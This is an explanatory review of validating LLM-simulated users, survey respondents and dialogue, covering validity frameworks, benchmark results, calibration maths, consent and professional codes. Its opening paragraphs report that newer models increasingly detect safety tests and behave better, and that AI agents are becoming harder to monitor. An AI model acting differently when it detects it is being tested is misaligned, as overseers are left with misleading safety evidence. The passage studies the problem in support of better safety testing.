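Developers also need to know how a chatbot treats someone in a mental health crisis, or someone who has come to depend on it for company. Experimenting on such people could harm them, so simulated users are a natural substitute. But a simulated user who describes the crisis clearly in the first message and gratefully accepts a helpline number makes the test too easy. A real person might mention the crisis in half a sentence after an hour on another subject, then reject the number. Dependence can take weeks of conversation to develop, but Leins and colleagues' simulated student lost most of the assigned symptoms within 28 turns. A good result in a short test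 with a cooperative simulated user is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for these people.

The chatbot may also detect that the conversation is a test and behave better than usual. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. Safety tests don't always involve a simulated user, and a model doesn't necessarily change its behaviour when it detects a test.

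Simulated users could easily reveal that a chatbot is being tested. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on descriptions of users' behaviour, and it distinguished real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy. A chatbot has no such training and sees only one conversation, but some models can sometimes tell the two apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues asked two leading models to pick out the human search user. The models were right 59% and 89% of the time when the alternative was a prompted simulator, but did no better than chance when it was a fine-tuned one.

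Fine-tuning on human messages might therefore make simulated users harder to recognise in safety tests too, though that study did not involve safety testing. It would not hide other clues, such as an implausible situation or a tool that returns inconsistent data. Developers can also monitor what models do in real use. The British government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical method, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, drew on the institute's tests of unreleased models and found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

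## Checks to make before using simulated social data

The right checks for simulated data depend on how the data will be used. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) build a framework on this principle in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*. *Predictive validity* means that simulated answers match those of the particular people they represent, which matters when filling in someone's missing answers. *Distributional validity* means that the distribution of answers has the right average, spread and shape. *Substantive validity* means that an analysis of the simulated data, such as a comparison between countries, gives the same result as an analysis of the human data.

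They gave four models the profiles of respondents to a 2024 survey across the European Union, and had the models answer questions about AI in each person's place. For comparison, they trained a *random forest*, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on some respondents' real answers and had it predict the others' answers. The table shows the results for general attitudes to AI.

| | Correlation with the person's own answers | Spread (human = 1) | Distance from human distribution | Correlation of country averages |
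|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.229 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.221 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.119 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.171 | 0.73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.250 | 0.58 |

(The random forest has no figure for countries because the researchers built the real country averages into its predictions.)

GPT came closest to the human distribution but was the worst of the four models at comparing countries. The random forest predicted individuals best, but its answers had only half the spread of people's answers. Good results on one subject are weak evidence of good results on another. On questions about specific uses of AI at work, such as automated dismissal, all four models' answers were 0.26 to 0.69 points less favourable than people's on a four-point scale.

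### How much evidence is enough

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer list of eleven tests. Some repeat or reword a question and check whether the simulated answers change as people's do. Others check whether questionnaires still measure separate traits, or whether distributions, subgroups and experimental effects match those in human data. All four authors work at Artificial Societies, a company that offers simulated audiences, so they have a commercial interest in the field. Even so, they report mostly poor results for the nine models they tested against 20 sources of human data.

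The benchmark counts too much consistency as an error. When a personality questionnaire contained the same statement twice, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models repeated their answers more often than people did, and Gemma did so 99% of the time. When researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning, people gave matching answers in about 85% of cases, while eight models did so every time. Models that were consistent on one test were not always consistent on another. Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers 93% of the time but endorsed opposite statements about the same personality in 21% of cases, compared with 8% for people.

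D'Ecclesiis and colleagues' measures would miss this problem because they compare one set of simulated answers with one set of human answers. The two frameworks also differ on which human data to compare simulations with. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues use survey answers. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, a companion to the benchmark, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) argue that most clients want to know what people will do, so simulations should be tested against behaviour. For example, an electricity company planning a cheap overnight tariff needs to know whether households will actually charge their cars at night. A simulation could match households' survey answers and still mispredict when they charge. Kutzner and colleagues also require separate results for the subgroups that a decision affects.

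The most important disagreement is about whether researchers can use simulations alone in the next study after a successful comparison with human data. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues would allow more demanding uses as the relevant evidence gets stronger. Hullman and colleagues call this approach *heuristic validation* and argue that it is never enough for confirmatory research, however close the match. They prefer *statistical calibration*, in which researchers include some human participants in every study and use their data to correct the simulated results.

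They argue that small errors can badly distort results when they are related to what the researcher is studying. In the earlier example of six voters, the simulated averages were exact, but the errors created a false difference between the parties. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time. An analysis that treated those labels as correct had a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

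Simulated answers can safely replace human ones only if the model has not seen the study's material in training and its errors do not change the averages that the analysis depends on. A researcher can check the second condition only by collecting the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

Hullman and colleagues' argument is convincing for claims about people. The other two frameworks are more useful for choosing between simulators, and for uses such as training a chatbot, where there is no single estimate to correct. Neither sets a universal pass mark, and a single score would be misleading. In Chidichimo and colleagues' results, for example, Qwen came closest to the human distribution of answers on one personality questionnaire but had the highest rate of contradictory answers on another.

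### A procedure for simulated dialogue

These frameworks mainly cover surveys and experiments. Dialogue needs more checks because each line depends on the lines before it. Suppose a developer has generated 5,000 phone calls between estranged siblings like Ruth and Daniel, to build a tool that warns people about hurtful remarks. The following steps would reveal most of the problems researchers have found in such data.

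1. **Record how the model produced the dialogue.** A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) lists what to keep in Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*: the exact model version, dates, prompts, system instructions, settings and code. For dialogue, the record should also state whether one model wrote both sides and what each speaker knew about the other. Companies update models without notice, so the developer should rerun a fixed set of prompts from time to time to detect changes.

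2. **Count the output that was discarded.** In Chidichimo and colleagues' tests, Gemma failed to rate the statement "Tell the truth" in 478 of 512 requests, apparently because it treated the statement as an instruction. If a model refuses to write the angriest calls and the software quietly replaces them, the remaining calls will be too calm.

3. **Check persona fit and contradictions.** The developer should score what the characters say to each other, since direct questions about the persona can miss drift. The target should be the rate of contradictions and changes of mind that the same judge finds in human conversations.

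4. **Compare the calls with held-out human dialogue.** "Held-out" means that nobody used these recordings to write prompts, choose a model or train it. With 40 recorded calls from 40 families, the developer could use 20 to improve the simulation and keep 20 for the final test. The split has to be by family, because lines from one call resemble each other. The developer can count features such as turn length, train a classifier and measure how one turn affects the next. Comparing two halves of the human recordings provides a baseline.

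5. **Check subgroups and diversity.** The developer should look at the whole set as well as individual calls, for instance by counting how many end in reconciliation. Results for each group need enough human data. In one of Chidichimo and colleagues' sources, only one of 400 combinations of question and demographic group had enough people for a comparison. A lack of detected errors in such a source would not show that the simulation treats groups equally well.

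6. **Use a judge from another model family, and check its decisions.** Rothschild and colleagues warn against having language models evaluate language models without human supervision, partly because models tend to prefer text written by models. Choosing a different family should reduce this bias, but models from different companies share many habits. People should therefore score a random sample, including calls that the judge passed.

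7. **Have people label the dialogue.** In PersonaConflicts, GPT-4 received instructions to include particular kinds of hurtful speech. A label based on such an instruction shows only what the model was asked to write. People should label the lines without seeing the instructions, and at least two should label each line so that the developer can measure how often they agree.

8. **Test the result on real data.** A tool trained on simulated calls has to work on recorded ones. The developer should also compare it with a tool trained only on the available human calls, to find out whether the simulated ones added anything.

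Human labels matter because generated lines don't always match the generator's instructions. Suppose the instructions call for a speaker to deny responsibility in 100 of 1,000 lines, and human readers find a denial in 70 of those lines and in 45 of the other 900. A detector that marked exactly those 100 lines would get a perfect score in the developer's own test against the instructions. But readers would see a denial in only 70% of the lines it marked, and it would miss 45 of the 115 denials they found (39%).

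Researchers who study the effect of a shared history by generating a call from each of two backstories also need to measure how much calls vary by chance. If a speaker is angrier in one call, the backstory may be the cause, but two calls from the same backstory would also differ. Chidichimo and colleagues recommend measuring this random variation by repeating the simulation under identical conditions. Even a difference larger than the random variation shows only how the model responds to the backstory. To claim that people respond in the same way, researchers need human conversations in which the shared history differs in the same way.

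### Minimum checks for each use

The table combines the frameworks' requirements with the problems that researchers have found in simulated dialogue. It lists the least that each use needs.

| | Exploration | Training | Evaluation | Claims about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of model, prompts and discards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, published |
| Persona fit and contradictions | People read a sample | Judge scores all, people check a sample | Judge scores all, people check a sample | Compare with human rates |
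| Held-out human dialogue | Helpful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subgroups and diversity | Look for missing behaviour | Groups who will use the system | Groups who will use the system | Every group the claim covers |
| Human labels | Not essential | A sample of the labels used in training | All labels used for scoring | A random sample, used to correct the rest |
| Test on real data | Human study before any conclusion | Trained system tested with people or their dialogue | Scores and rankings compared with human tests of several systems | Human data from the same study, with a correction |
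| Plan fixed in advance | Not essential | Pass mark | Pass mark | Preregistration |

Exploration needs the fewest checks because a human study follows. But Hullman and colleagues describe simulations of published psychology and management experiments in which, depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulation. A researcher who uses simulation to choose between ideas will therefore test many false leads on people. Simulation can also reject ideas that would have worked, which is harder to notice because nobody runs a human study on them. Testing a few of the rejected ideas on people would show how often this happens.

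Claims about people need the strictest checks. Rothschild and colleagues consider synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in survey research, especially when these replace people entirely. They recommend including at least some human respondents in any such study.

### Correcting a simulated average with human answers

Statistical calibration requires some people whose real and simulated answers are both available. In its simplest form, the researcher measures how far the simulation is off for those people and applies the same correction to everyone else:

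corrected average = simulated average + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults would phone an estranged sibling after a parent's death. A model answers for 10,000 personas and 62% say yes, an average of 0.62. The researcher also asks 200 people, whose real answers average 0.50, and has the model answer as each of them, which gives an average of 0.60. The simulation is 0.10 too high for these people, so the corrected average is

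0.62 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.52

The result also equals the human average plus an adjustment: 0.50 + (0.62 − 0.60). The model gives the 200 people a slightly lower average (0.60) than the 10,000 personas (0.62), which suggests the researcher happened to recruit people who are slightly less likely than most to phone. The adjustment raises the estimate by 0.02 to allow for this.

The correction works only if the 200 people and the 10,000 personas represent the same population, or the researcher weights them so that they do, and if the model was not trained on the 200 people's answers. It then removes the simulation's bias on average, however inaccurate the model is, although any single estimate can still be wrong by chance.

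Removing the bias doesn't make the estimate precise. If the model can barely tell who would phone, the gap between 0.62 and 0.60 is mostly noise, and adding all of it makes the estimate worse. Hullman and colleagues describe a version that adds only a fraction λ of the gap:

estimate = 0.50 + λ × (0.62 − 0.60)

With λ = 0, the researcher ignores the simulation, and with λ = 1, the estimate is the simple correction. The precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the real and simulated answers of the same people. If both sets of answers vary equally, *n* people and *N* additional personas give an estimate as precise as one from this many people alone:

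effective sample size = n / (1 − 2λρ + λ²(1 + n/N))

The best value of λ is ρ / (1 + n/N). The table shows what the 200 people are worth when *N* is 10,000.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Simple correction (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 123 people | 208 people |
| 0.4 | 164 people | 237 people |
| 0.8 | 476 people | 537 people |

At a correlation of 0.2, the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the simulation, and the loss is equivalent to discarding 77 of the 200 human answers. The correction improves precision only when the correlation exceeds 0.51. With the best λ, which is about 0.2 when the correlation is 0.2, the estimate is 0.504 and the 10,000 simulated answers add the equivalent of eight people. At a correlation of 0.8, the estimate is 0.516 and the effective sample size rises from 200 to 537. An unlimited number of personas would raise it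 only to 556.

Correlations as high as 0.8 are rare for individual answers. The best digital twins in Peng and colleagues' main comparison reached about 0.2, and the four models in the European survey reached 0.37 to 0.40 on general attitudes to AI. Hullman and colleagues report similarly modest gains in practice. In a study of moral dilemmas, 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human ones as informative as at most 11,275, an increase of about 13%. Another project, which used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, gained up to 14%. Whether a gain of this size justifies running the simulation depends on the cost of recruiting people, so it matters more in a trial with hard-to-find patients than in an online poll.

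The researcher also has to estimate λ from the paired answers, which is unreliable with very few people. Each subgroup needs its own paired answers, because a correction for the overall average does not fix the subgroup results. If the simulation is 0.20 too high for men and exactly right for women, and the sample is half men, the average correction of −0.10 leaves the men's result 0.10 too high and makes the women's 0.10 too low.

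Calibration may help more when a model labels recorded dialogue than when it invents dialogue. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains when a model labels text or images, because people tend to agree more on how to label the same item than they do in their opinions. A researcher with 10,000 recorded family calls could have a model mark the ones that contain an apology, ask people to check a random 200, and use their answers to correct the model's total.

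### Too many reasonable choices

Before generating data, a researcher must choose a model, its settings, the details in each persona and how to ask the questions. If the researcher can try many combinations and report the one that looks best, the result will look better than it should. Psychologists call this freedom *analytic flexibility*, and it has produced many unreliable findings in studies of people.

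In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much these choices matter. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two short questionnaires, one on racial preferences and one on belief in a just world. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, combining nine models with different settings, three amounts of demographic information and three ways of dividing the questions between prompts. The simulations varied widely in how well they ranked the people, reproduced the spread of answers and matched the correlation between the two questionnaires. Those that did well on one measure often did badly on another, so no single method was best.

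Cummins then used 66 alternative methods to repeat one of Argyle and colleagues' studies, which had compared how survey answers are related in human and simulated data. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher could have defended any of these methods in a paper, and the conclusion would have depended on which one they picked.

Some choices matter less than others. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues ran three of their models at a lower and a higher *temperature*, which controls how random the output is, and found little difference. But researchers can't know in advance which choices will matter in a new study, so they should repeat the analysis with several reasonable alternatives and report all the results.

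*Preregistration* means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. For a simulation, the plan should name the model version, prompts, settings, number of runs, rules for discarding output and the comparison that will determine success. Rothschild and colleagues also advise setting acceptable levels of performance before using an AI tool in a study. Preregistration offers less protection here than in research with people, because a simulation can take minutes and cost very little. Someone could try 200 versions in an afternoon and then preregister the one that gave the best result. A dated log of every run would reveal this.

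The strongest protection is human data that nobody has looked at. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which researchers defined a large set of possible economic games and sampled from it at random. They used some of the sampled games to find the best prompts and the rest to measure accuracy. Even if they had tried hundreds of prompts on the first group, the accuracy on the second would still have been a fair estimate for the whole set of games.

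### Consent from the people behind the personas

Researchers who base personas on real people's interviews, messages or survey records should check whether those people agreed to this. The Insights Association's *Code in Action*, guidance from a US trade body for market research, points out that survey respondents may not expect their answers to help create simulated respondents. This use may be a material change from the original purpose. The guidance recommends that consent forms explain any modelling or simulation in plain language. If an existing form does not cover it, researchers should consider carefully whether to use the data at all.

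Relationship data are harder to handle because one person's account of a quarrel contains private information about someone else. If Ruth agrees to let researchers build a persona from her messages, they also receive Daniel's side of the conversation and details of his debts, without his consent. Cautious researchers would ask both of them, or remove everything that Daniel wrote or that describes him, which might leave too little to simulate the relationship.

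Removing names is not enough to protect participants. A life story that mentions a builder, a retired teacher and a disputed house sale could identify the family to anyone who knows them. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) tells researchers to consider what readily available AI tools could infer from information about participants before releasing it. Consent forms should also explain what happens if someone withdraws, because removing a transcript's influence from a model already trained on it is harder than deleting the transcript.

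### What professional bodies require

AAPOR's members amended this code in June 2026, a month after the task force published its report. The new version defines participants and respondents as human beings, so a simulated person is neither. Under the code, researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI, and they must identify any AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion. By this standard, the common term "synthetic respondent" is misleading. The task force also avoids "synthetic sample" because nobody has drawn a sample of people.

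The code requires researchers to describe how they generated AI responses, what else they used AI for, and how people checked the output. They must also report the number of human responses. The researcher in the worked example would therefore report 200 respondents, not 10,200, and could add that the simulation made the estimate about as precise as one from 208 people. Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting the number of AI responses as a measure of data quality, because a model can easily generate more responses with the same errors.

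The code does not always require researchers to publish their prompts or model settings for AI-generated responses. The task force lists these as *enhanced* disclosures, which it urges academic journals to require. This is a reasonable compromise for a company that uses a commercial platform and cannot see the prompts. But the differences Cummins found between methods suggest that readers can't judge a simulated result without this information.

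Market research has a similar code from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and ESOMAR, an international research industry association. The code applies to clients and agencies as well as researchers, according to the ICC's *Marketing and advertising* page. According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, the 2025 edition requires public disclosure when published research used AI or synthetic data. It also requires researchers to disclose gaps in the research and the extent of human oversight. Daily Research News Online reports that the code defines synthetic data and synthetic personas, that it binds all ESOMAR members, and that more than 60 associations in over 50 countries have endorsed it.

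These codes bind members of professional bodies and mainly cover research. A start-up that trains a companion chatbot on simulated family quarrels may not belong to any of these bodies, but it could still publish the same information, which its customers would need to judge the product. The rules are also likely to change. AAPOR has set up a subcommittee to continue the work, according to its *Task Force on Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research Report*, and the task force expects digital twins to blur the line between human and simulated answers.
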